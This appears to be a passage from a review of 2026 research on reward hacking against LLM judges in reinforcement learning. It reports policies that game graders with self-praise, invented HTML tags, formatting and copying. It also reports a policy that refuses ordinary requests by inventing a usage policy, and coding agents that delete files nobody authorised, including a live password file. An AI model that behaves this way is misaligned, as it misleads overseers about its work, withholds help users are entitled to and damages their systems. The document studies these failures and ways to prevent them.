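A judge that grades on a scale can fail less visibly, because the outputs still look like attempts at an answer. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K. The judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, received the problem and the true answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. A rule that compared final answers was the independent check.

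In the run with the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the judge's score climbed steeply while accuracy on the test problems peaked early and then declined. The policy had learned to write extra brackets and invent HTML tags, and the judge rewarded both. The larger policy did worse, solving 37.5% of the test problems before training and 1.9% afterwards.

| Reward and safeguard | 0.5B policy, % correct | 1.5B policy, % correct |
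|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| Judge, no safeguard | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| Judge, penalty on drift | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Judge, gradient regularisation | 41.0 | 67.8 |
| Rule, no safeguard | 52.1 | 72.9 |
| Rule, penalty on drift | 44.2 | 72.4 |
| Rule, gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 |

The figures for the smaller policy are averages over three seeds, while those for the larger one come from single runs. Because five of ten runs collapsed, the exact numbers from a single run are weak evidence.

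Gradient regularisation is the remedy that Ackermann and colleagues propose. The usual penalty on drift keeps the policy near its starting point, where the judge is presumably still accurate, but it also limits what the policy can learn. Gradient regularisation lets the policy move as far as it likes and penalises steepness instead. If φ stands for the policy's parameters and r̄(φ) for its average reward, training maximises

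$$\bar r(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\phi\, \bar r(\phi) \rVert^2$$

The gradient ∇r̄ describes how the reward changes when the parameters change slightly. Its squared length measures how steep that change is, and γ sets the strength of the penalty.

The argument for penalising large gradients starts from the assumption that the true quality of an answer changes only gradually between similar answers. If adding a few brackets to a response makes the judge's reward leap, the judge must have misgraded at least one of the two versions. A policy that relies on such a leap loses a lot of reward when its parameters shift a little, so the gradient around it tends to be large. Penalising large gradients therefore steers training towards regions where similar answers earn similar rewards. In the unprotected GSM8K run, the gradient did grow as the policy began to exploit the judge.

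The exact penalty would take a lot of computation, so the researchers estimate it by calculating the gradient twice on the same outputs, once at the current parameters and once a small step further along. In their experiments on MATH, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters when generating the outputs takes 7.4 seconds.

The theory behind gradient regularisation is weaker than the experimental results. The proof assumes that actions are continuous and normally distributed around a mean, and neither is true of text. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that the method doesn't protect against regions where the reward is flat but wrong. They did not find one, but an opener that a judge accepts on almost every question could produce such a region, because swapping one opener for another would barely change the reward. Nobody seems to have tried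 gradient regularisation on that kind of collapse.

Even with this safeguard, both policies scored well below the ones trained on the rule. They also scored below the policies trained on the rule without regularisation, by 11 points for the smaller policy and 5 for the larger. Code can check answers to school arithmetic, so a judge was not the best choice for this task. The comparison was possible only because such a rule existed.

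### Adding a known bias to the judge

Most tasks that need a judge have no fixed rule to check its scores against, so a team that sees the score rise cannot tell how much of the rise comes from better work. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with CHERRL, an environment that gives the judge a known bias and separately records how much reward the bias contributes.

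CHERRL uses two judges. One scores the response against a rubric in the ordinary way, which gives the clean reward. The other only checks whether the response has a particular feature, such as praise of itself, and returns b = 1 if it does and b = 0 if it does not. The policy trains on the sum:

$$r_{\text{biased}} = r_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

The constant α sets the size of the bonus and was 0.5 in the main experiments. The policy receives only the total reward, but the researchers can track the clean reward and the bonus separately. The clean reward is a reference point rather than ground truth, because it comes from an ordinary LLM judge with its own biases.

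The researchers tested four biases: toward particular words, a prescribed structure, blessings addressed to the reader, and self-praise. They added each bias to two tasks, following instructions (the VerInstruct dataset) and answering health questions (HealthBench), for a total of eight runs. The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO, and both judges ran on Qwen3.5-27B.

The policy picks up a feature gradually, so identifying when exploitation begins takes some care. Wang and colleagues set the onset at the first step where two smoothed measures both passed a threshold: the average gap between the biased and the clean reward, and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature. The gap equals α times the share of all responses with the feature, so a gap of 0.25 means that half of them have it. Because any single threshold would be arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs and took the most common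 result. The 12 pairs gave onsets within about 50 steps of each other for five of the runs, but for the structure bias on VerInstruct the onsets ranged from step 301 to step 443.

The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The table lists the runs for each task in order of onset. The last column shows how the models performed after training, on IFBench (a separate test of instruction following) for the VerInstruct runs and on HealthBench for the others.

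| Task and bias | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Test score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct: before training | | | 31.7 |
| VerInstruct: no added bias | | | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct: particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct: structure | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct: self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct: blessings | | never | |
| HealthBench: before training | | | 42.8 |
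| HealthBench: no added bias | | | 47.4 |
| HealthBench: blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench: particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench: self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench: structure | | never | |

The odds ratio helps explain the order. It compares the odds that a successful response has the feature with the odds that an unsuccessful one does, measured over the first 60 steps, before exploitation began in any run. A ratio above 1 means that the feature tends to accompany good answers. Within each task, the higher the ratio, the sooner the policy exploited the bias. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the clean reward makes such a feature more common even without the bonus, because the feature accompanies good answers. Self-praise went with poor answers at first, so the clean reward discouraged it and the policy took longer to exploit it. The order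 was the same when they changed α to 0.3 or 1.0. Each task had only three exploited biases, though, so the pattern is plausible but not established.

The exploits that took hold later also did the most damage. Self-praise was the last to appear on both tasks and left the policy 9.6 and 11.3 points below the model trained without the added bias. This agrees with the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, where triggers that came with wrong answers did far more damage than triggers that came with right ones. Training that looks healthy for a few hundred steps therefore rules out the quick exploits but not the most harmful kind.

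The models did not learn to add blessings on VerInstruct or to use the prescribed structure on HealthBench. The researchers think these features were too rare on those tasks for the models to get enough exposure to them, and that longer training might have produced them.

Once a policy had found a bias, how fast the favored feature spread depended on how easily the policy could produce it. In most of the exploited runs, use of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The favored structure spread more slowly. On VerInstruct, it took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses, regardless of the size of the bonus. When asked to produce each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the particular words every time but the structure only 66% of the time. A more capable policy would presumably produce the structure more reliably.

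Among the models trained on VerInstruct, the policy that had learned to praise itself scored lowest on IFBench but highest on Arena-Hard, where an LLM compares pairs of answers to general requests. Its Arena-Hard score was 10.5, slightly above the 10.3 of the model before training, so that test alone would not have revealed the damage. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy's habits happened to suit the LLM that did the comparing, and a second judge is not an independent check if it has the same weakness as the first.

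CHERRL makes exploitation easier to study than it is in practice, and probably easier for the policy to learn. A bonus of 0.5 is large when the researchers counted any response with a clean score above 0.5 as a success, and a real judge's bias is seldom a fixed amount added for a single feature. The results also come from one small policy. They are useful mainly because the researchers knew what the policy was exploiting and when it started. The researchers also used this knowledge to test an agent that looks for exploitation in training logs.

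### Copying instead of answering

Rewarding a system for staying faithful to the documents it answers questions from creates an obvious shortcut, because the surest way to be faithful is to copy. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports training runs in which four models were rewarded for faithfulness and tested on ASQA, a set of factual questions that need long answers. With GRPO and a penalty on drift, the Llama models copied more and more of their sources as training went on. The Qwen models avoided mistakes by declining to answer. Their refusals rose from the first checkpoint and reached 29% of answers for Qwen3.5-4B.

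Adding a penalty for copying reduced the copying, but the answers then became shorter, and a growing share were refusals or said nothing of substance. An empty answer contains no copied text and no unsupported claims, so it earns the faithfulness reward and avoids the penalty. Penalizing one shortcut helps only if a real answer is then the easiest way left to earn the reward, and here an empty answer was easier.

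An LLM judge may miss any of this, or may even reward it. The researchers used two judges to compare the finished models, and first checked whether each judge favored copied text. One of them, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, chose the copied version of an answer in 62.9% of pairs. To keep such preferences from deciding the result, they wrote the grading instructions before sending any trained model's answers to a judge. The instructions gave no credit for length and counted a refusal as correct only when the documents lacked the answer.

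### One strange curve out of sixteen

The cases so far come from researchers who were already studying judges or who began to when a training run failed. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a failure that occurred during unrelated work on training models to decline unanswerable questions. Su compared four mixtures of rewards on each of four base models, for a total of 16 runs. Fifteen looked normal. The failure occurred in the other run, which trained Qwen3-4B only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and used GPT-4o to compare the model's answers with the reference answers.

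The share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct changed little for about 400 steps, then rose from about 30% to about 95% within a few hundred steps. It rose just as abruptly, from about 5% to about 95%, on SimpleQA, a different set of factual questions that the policy had never trained on. A 4-billion-parameter model does not suddenly learn that many obscure facts. The run was also easier to notice because there were 15 other curves to compare it with.

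Su checked the result with a simple rule that searched each response for the reference answer or its main words. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o judged 31.3% of the responses correct, but the rule found a match in only 6.7% of the 150. Before training, GPT-4o had judged 5.3% correct and the rule had matched 8.0%. So the policy had learned no new facts, but its judged score had risen about sixfold. The rule misses correct answers that are worded differently, but it would have to miss nearly all of them to account for the gap. Su does not explain why the judged score was 31.3% on this sample when the training curve reached about 95%.

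Su then graded the same responses five times. On SimpleQA, the share judged correct stayed between 32% and 34%, and at least 95% of the responses got the same verdict every time. The judge was making the kind of systematic error that a policy can learn to trigger.

The policy had learned to add headings and made-up context to its responses. On HotpotQA, 59% of them had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had a made-up "Key context" section. To test whether style alone could raise the judged score, Su asked GPT-4o to add headings and bullet points to responses from several of the models without changing the answers. The untrained model's score on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. The exploiting policy's score on HotpotQA fell from 50.7% to 46.7%, perhaps because its own style already suited the judge better than GPT-4o's did. But its score on SimpleQA rose by 10 points,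 so it had not fully exploited the judge's bias. Su doesn't report how many rewritten responses still lacked the reference answer, and GPT-4o might have corrected a few.

Afterwards Su replaced the judge. The old one had a long prompt, full of worked examples and rules for special cases, and there was some randomness in its verdicts. The new judge has a five-line prompt, is instructed only to decide whether the two answers mean the same thing, and runs without randomness. Su has since trained many more models and has not seen the problem again.

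That is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the new prompt prevented the failure. The failure had appeared in only one of 16 runs, so it might not have recurred with the old judge either, and Su does not report repeating the original run with either judge. Su also uses the new judge for both training and evaluation. If a policy learned to fool it, the evaluation scores would rise along with the reward, and only a separate check, such as the search for reference answers, would reveal that the policy was fooling the judge.

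### Odd habits that do no harm

Some tricks that a policy learns for reward are harmless. Gupta and Joshi mention that some policies learn to put their final answer in a LaTeX box because the checker looks for one. This is gaming in a sense, but the policy gets no reward unless the answer in the box is right, and the box does not make the response worse for a reader.

The harm from a rewarded pattern depends largely on whether its reward adds to the reward for a good answer or replaces it. In CHERRL, the bonus is added to the clean reward. Once every response in a group contains a blessing, the bonus cancels out and only the clean reward separates the responses, so the policy can keep adding blessings and still improve. On HealthBench, the policy that had learned to bless its readers ended at 43.2, slightly above where it started, but it gained less than half of the 4.6 points that training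 without the bias had gained.

When nearly every response is just the opener "Thought Process:" and the judge gives nearly all of them full marks, training doesn't push the policy toward correct answers. A correct answer earns no more than an empty one, and the policy hardly ever produces a correct answer to reinforce.

A good test of which case applies is to add the pattern to answers known to be wrong and grade them again. A wrong number still fails with a box around it, but headings and bullet points raised the untrained model's judged score on SimpleQA by 12 points, even though its answers were supposed to be unchanged. How strange the output looks is a poor guide. Su's policy wrote tidy, well-organised responses that were mostly wrong. Self-praise is merely annoying to read, yet it pushed the policy below its starting point on both of CHERRL's tasks.

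## Do stronger judges, reasoning judges or panels solve the problem?

When a judge makes exploitable mistakes, a team can try to reduce them by using a more capable judge, letting the judge reason before it scores, or combining the verdicts of several judges. Each of these can improve training, but none reliably stops exploitation, and none fixes a rubric that rewards the wrong things.

### A stronger judge makes fewer mistakes

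In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, the open-weight reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B. The training data were 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. They did four runs with the same settings, one for each judge in each subject. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the policy's responses with the same rubrics, but only for evaluation.

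Before training, the researchers compared several candidate judges with the panel's majority verdict on responses from the untrained policy. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92.1% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. Most of its disagreements were false positives, meaning it credited a criterion that the panel did not. These made up 10.3% of all medical criteria and 19.8% of all science criteria.

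To separate real improvement from exploitation during training, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at what the policy had just learned to get credit for. Every 25 steps, they graded its responses to 300 test prompts. They called a criterion newly credited if the training judge marked it as met at this checkpoint but not at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel judges reject:

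$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, n_j\, u_j}{\sum_j w_j\, n_j}$$

The sums cover every criterion of every test prompt. Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, n_j is 1 if the criterion is newly credited and otherwise 0, and u_j is 1 if the panel rejects it unanimously and otherwise 0. Suppose the training judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight, and the panel rejects four of them unanimously and a fifth by two votes to one. The exploitation rate is 40%, because the fifth rejection wasn't unanimous and doesn't count.

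Under GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies did no better with the weak judge. In repeats of the medical run with the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

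The rise is more informative than the level, because a policy words its answers a little differently at each checkpoint, so some borderline criteria will switch to "met" even if it has learned nothing, and many of those switches will be mistakes. Some of the rise may also come from real gains shrinking, which leaves a larger share of mistakes among the new credits. But the policy trained with the weak judge also declined on HealthBench, whose scores do not depend on the training rubrics. It peaked at 29.3% after 200 steps and fell to 27.7% by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and stayed close to that. The weak judge's policy still finished well above its starting score of 21.4%, so on this measure, training with the weak judge missed some of the possible improvement but did not make the model worse than before.

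Gupta and Joshi report a similar benefit in coding. Also in coding, Plesner and colleagues reached a best validation reward of 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. The benefit can be smaller when the alternative is already good. xVerify is far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker for mathematics, but using it as the reward added only 0.8 points.

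### The same mistakes, less often

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four runs. GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence explaining why each had been credited, and a smaller model sorted these explanations into three types. The table shows what each type of mistake would look like for one criterion from their rubrics, which requires a response to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy and that this dilutes the blood.

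| Mistake | Share of cases | A response that would get false credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Says that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass, but never mentions dilution |
| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | Says that mild anaemia is common in pregnancy, and the judge fills in the reason |
| Matching the topic instead of the claim | 29.4% | Says that the blood changes in several ways during pregnancy |

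The weak judge produced about seven times as many of these cases as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both, across both subjects and throughout training. The prompt told both judges to reject a criterion if any part of it was unmet, so clear instructions were not enough to prevent these mistakes. Splitting compound criteria into separate items should remove some of the mistakes in the first row, though the researchers did not test this.

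The panel's accuracy limits what these results can show. On a separate set of responses graded by medical and science experts, the panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so it matched the experts about as well as the panel did. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. The strong judge's low exploitation rate therefore shows that it agrees with other strong models, but they could all be making the same mistakes. Each configuration also had only one training run.

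### Correct verdicts on a poor rubric

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a bad answer, because the rubric may leave out something that matters. To check for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the trained and untrained models' responses to 500 prompts, using the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it.

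When the judges had no rubric, they also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

A plausible explanation is that, under these rubrics, an extra claim could earn credit while a false one barely lowered the score. Criteria that ask a response to contain something, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Training raised the share of criteria met in the first group from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share in the second fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average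 response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation because they did not retrain the policy on a rebalanced rubric. The comparison without a rubric was also not quite neutral, because its prompt included instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That probably counted against the trained model, and no human readers checked the result. I trust the direction of the result more than its size, since the same pattern appeared with each of the three judges separately.

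A better judge fixes wrong verdicts but not a wrong rubric, as Gupta and Joshi point out. A team can tell which problem it has by regrading the trained policy's outputs with a stronger judge and the same rubric. If the score drops, the training judge was giving wrong verdicts. If the score holds but careful readers without the rubric prefer the old model's outputs, the rubric is at fault.

A team can easily have both problems. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, so wrong verdicts seem to have caused more than half of the fall. But even the best of the four policies, the science policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, won only 37.6% of comparisons with its starting model when a judge compared the two without a rubric.

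### Judges that reason before they score

GPT-OSS-120B reasons before it answers and GPT-4o-mini does not, so some of the difference between them may come from the reasoning. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning more directly in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the "gold" judge, whose scores they treated as the truth. It scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and they trained Qwen3 models as judges on these scores. Some learned to give a score immediately. Others learned to write out reasoning like the gold judge's first, and were then trained further with reinforcement learning. The researchers used the trained judges to reward three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and had the gold judge score the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

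The policies exploited every judge that scored without reasoning. Most of them eventually got the top score of 9 from the judge they trained on, while the gold judge's score rose for a while and then fell steeply. A larger judge delayed the fall and raised the peak, but even a 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it, and neither did a penalty on drift.

The gold score kept rising when policies were trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set would not have predicted this. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge slightly better than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge (87.8 compared with 85.9 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, multiplied by 100). Adding rubrics written by the gold judge raised the larger judge's agreement to 89.7, higher than any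 reasoning judge's in the study, but the policies still exploited it.

The policies' outputs undercut this apparent win for reasoning judges. The gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. By then, the policy based on Llama-3.1-8B was refusing ordinary requests, inventing a usage policy that forbade them, and adding a passage that praised the refusal. It declined to write an essay about personal habits, and the gold judge gave the refusal top marks. The researchers read more than 100 of its outputs and found this strategy throughout. The judge's prompt already had safeguards against such tricks, and rewriting it to target this one did not help.

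The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, this policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compares pairs of answers, learned a related strategy and scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, about level with OpenAI's o3. Policies based on Qwen models did not do as well on Arena-Hard, so the starting model also matters.

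Liu and colleagues found that reasoning judges had to be trained to copy the gold judge's reasoning. When the judges were trained by reinforcement learning alone, policies exploited them in the usual way and the gold score fell. Judges that wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning before scoring also trained policies that the gold judge scored higher than those trained by judges that wrote 200 or 43.

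One explanation is that a judge that has learned to reason like the gold judge also makes its mistakes, so the same outputs fool both. If so, the judge's reasoning led the policy to an exploit that also worked on the stronger model. This is arguably worse for a team than an ordinary collapse, because the stronger model it would use to check the results also gives them high scores.

It also makes the results from Mahmoud and colleagues seem less reliable. The judge that seemed safe in their runs, GPT-OSS-120B, is the same model that gave full marks to refusals here. Their main runs ended after about 475 steps, well before the policies here began to exploit the judge. The two experiments use different batch sizes, so their step counts aren't directly comparable, and a refusal is less likely to score well against a rubric full of specific medical facts. Still, a flat exploitation rate over a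 few hundred steps is weak evidence about a longer run.

Reasoning judges also require a lot of compute. In this experiment, they needed four nodes with eight GPUs each, as many as training the policy did.

### Why nine judges are worth about two

The case for a panel goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters are added, if each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. Three independent judges that are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 89.6% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

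Most panels lie somewhere in between, and a standard formula from survey statistics says where. Suppose that k judges have equal error rates and that the average correlation between their errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is then (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k times the variance for a single judge. For n independent judges it would be 1/n times. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the panel:

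$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 human annotators counted as correct. Over 1,000 pairs, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

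The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%, and on two similar datasets the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. However, a team needs some labelled data to find out which judge is best. Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 pairs, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

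The usual ways to improve a panel did not help much. Established vote-weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Using judges from different developers made little difference, since the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a few of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings that most annotators did not choose. But Kohli got a similar figure, 2.0 effective votes, on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses and the right answers are more clear-cut.

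Newer models still tend to make the same mistakes as one another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench comparisons. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

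Weaker judges made more independent mistakes. Adding five small open-weight models to a panel of six frontier models raised the number of effective votes, a measure of the panel's independence, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the eleven-model panel's majority was less accurate, at 91.5%, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

### Voting when the policy is searching for mistakes

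All of these figures come from fixed sets of items. A panel helps less in training, because a majority vote is best at cancelling random errors, which GRPO already tolerates fairly well. Voting does not correct a systematic error that most of the judges share.

A panel can still help against exploits that fool only some of its members. Lyu and colleagues' two related judges accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer on 63% and 13% of problems. If a team had rewarded only responses that both judges accepted, "{" would have earned a reward on at most 13% of problems, and the team would not have needed to know in advance which judge was worse. However, more good answers would have been rejected, because they too would have needed both judges to accept them.

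Averaging the scores gives much weaker protection. An exploit that fools one of two judges earns 0.5 instead of 1, but on a hard prompt it may be the only response in its group that earns anything. In that case averaging has no effect on the update, because GRPO removes the scale of the rewards and so gives a lone 0.5 the same advantage as a lone 1.

### Using disagreement inside the reward

Gupta and Joshi found no study that had tested methods for combining correlated judges inside reinforcement learning. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) have since trained policies on the combined scores of two judges, using a method called RaRE that also accounts for the judges' uncertainty and disagreement.

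Each judge reads the whole rubric and rates a response from 1 to 5. Instead of taking only the rating that the judge outputs, RaRE reads the probability that the judge gives to each of the five ratings. From these it computes the judge's expected rating E and the variance V, which is large when the judge is torn between ratings. The judge's confidence is c = 1/(1 + V), and the reward is the average of the expected ratings, weighted by confidence and divided by 5:

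$$r = \frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{c_1E_1 + c_2E_2}{c_1 + c_2}$$

Suppose one judge puts all its probability on a score of 4, and the other splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4. The first has E = 4, V = 0 and c = 1, and the second has E = 3, V = 1 and c = 0.5. The weighted average is (4 + 1.5)/1.5 ≈ 3.67, which is a little closer to the confident judge's score than the plain average of 3.5 is, and the reward is 0.73.

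RaRE also measures the gap between the two ratings. In the medical experiments, if the gap was larger than 1.2 points, RaRE replaced the response's reward with the mean reward of the remaining responses in its group. The response's advantage is then zero, so the update neither encourages nor discourages it.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base as the policy, using the medical and science rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards*. The table gives HealthBench scores for their best pair of judges.

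| Reward | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| (Before training) | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 33.9 |
| Both, weighted by confidence | 33.0 |
| Both, weighted by confidence, large disagreements neutralised | 36.4 |

Combining the scores was no better than using either judge alone. Results improved only when RaRE also neutralised the disagreements. A different pair showed the same pattern. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite alone gave 29.6% and DeepSeek-V3.1 alone gave 33.8%. Their plain average gave 30.7%, and neutralising large disagreements raised this to 34.7%.

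GPT-4o-mini supplied rewards and also graded this test, so the researchers regraded the responses with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another developer. RaRE still came first, with 35.5%. The policy trained on GPT-4o-mini alone fell from 33.9% to 30.8%, which suggests that part of its original score came from suiting that judge. RaRE's judges cost $4.46 for a full run, while a single GPT-4o judge cost $18.42 and trained a worse policy.

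Most of the disagreements arose because one judge was too lenient. In additional runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model, RaRE neutralised about a quarter of 25,600 responses, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of these. In one example, the rubric required a clear statement that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. GPT-4o-mini gave 4.99 out of 5 to a response arguing that overriding it could be justified, while DeepSeek gave it 1.96. In a pair like this, the stricter judge vetoes the lenient judge's false positives.

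The filter's veto is mild, because a response that fools one judge gets an advantage of zero, when an accurate grader would have given it a negative advantage. Liu, Harrington and colleagues also warn that the filter could discard a response when one judge has correctly spotted a safety problem that the other missed. And the filter can't detect an output that both judges wrongly accept, because they agree.

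I would treat the gain of 2.5 points with some caution. Lowering the cut-off from 1.2 to 1.0 rating points reduced the HealthBench score on half of the prompts from 36.5% to 23.5%, and raising it to 1.4 gave 33.7%. A sound method should not be that sensitive to the cut-off, so some of this is probably variation between training runs, which the HealthBench confidence intervals leave out because they cover only the choice of test prompts. On GPQA-Diamond, averaged over five runs, RaRE scored 41.2% and the best single judge 40.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The runs also lasted only 100 steps, so they provide little evidence about slow exploits. In CHERRL, self-praise took more than 450 steps to take hold, and the refusal strategy took at least 700.

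### Faults that no judge has been asked to look for

More judging can remove many wrong verdicts, and a second judge is most useful when it is strict where the first is lenient. But neither helps with a fault that the rubric leaves out. The panel that preferred the trained medical model on 85.8% of prompts consisted of three of the strongest models then available, applying the rubric they were given. Using that panel as the reward would have pushed the policy towards the same long answers.

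*Judging the Judges* found a second example: GPT-OSS-120B applies rubrics more accurately than GPT-4o-mini, but the policy trained with it wrote longer answers. Before training, about 4% of the policy's responses reached 4,000 characters. After training, 97% did with GPT-OSS-120B as the only judge, compared with 43% with GPT-4o-mini.

Adding a length penalty to the GPT-4o-mini reward did help, with the judge and rubric unchanged. Only 0.2% of responses then reached 4,000 characters, and the policy's score on a 1,000-prompt sample of HealthBench rose slightly, from 29.6% to 31.4%.

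## What does a model learn from a grader that penalises doing too much?

A length penalty is simple to apply because length can be measured without considering the request, whereas judging whether an agent did too much requires knowing what the user asked for. Deleting a folder is correct if the user asked for that, but a serious fault if the user asked only for a list of its contents. A grader can penalise such faults during training, but the important result is how the agent behaves afterwards, on tasks that were not graded.

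### Actions that nobody authorised

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who casually asks a coding agent to tidy up a folder of five files. Two are rubbish and two belong to the project. The fifth, .env.old, holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five when running on Sonnet 4.6. An ordinary test would have passed, because the rubbish was gone.

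Their definition of an overeager action has two parts. Let A be the set of actions that the request authorises, explicitly or implicitly. Let W(a) be everything that action a changes, R(a) everything it reads, and S a list of sensitive places such as password files. The action is overeager if

$$a \notin A \quad \text{and} \quad \big(W(a) \neq \varnothing \ \text{ or } \ R(a) \cap S \neq \varnothing\big)$$

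An unauthorised action counts as doing too much only if it changes something or reads something sensitive, so opening an extra harmless file does not count. The hard part is deciding which actions are authorised, because users rarely list what an agent must leave alone.

*SNARE* (2026) found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of 10,000 runs on ordinary requests, across four agents and five models. Its method steers towards scenarios that have already caused trouble, so this figure does not measure how often the behaviour occurs in everyday use.

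Over-action can also be mild. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, gave models short programs with small planted bugs. In one case, a one-line change was enough to fix the bug, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Both fixes passed the same five tests.

### Two hypotheses

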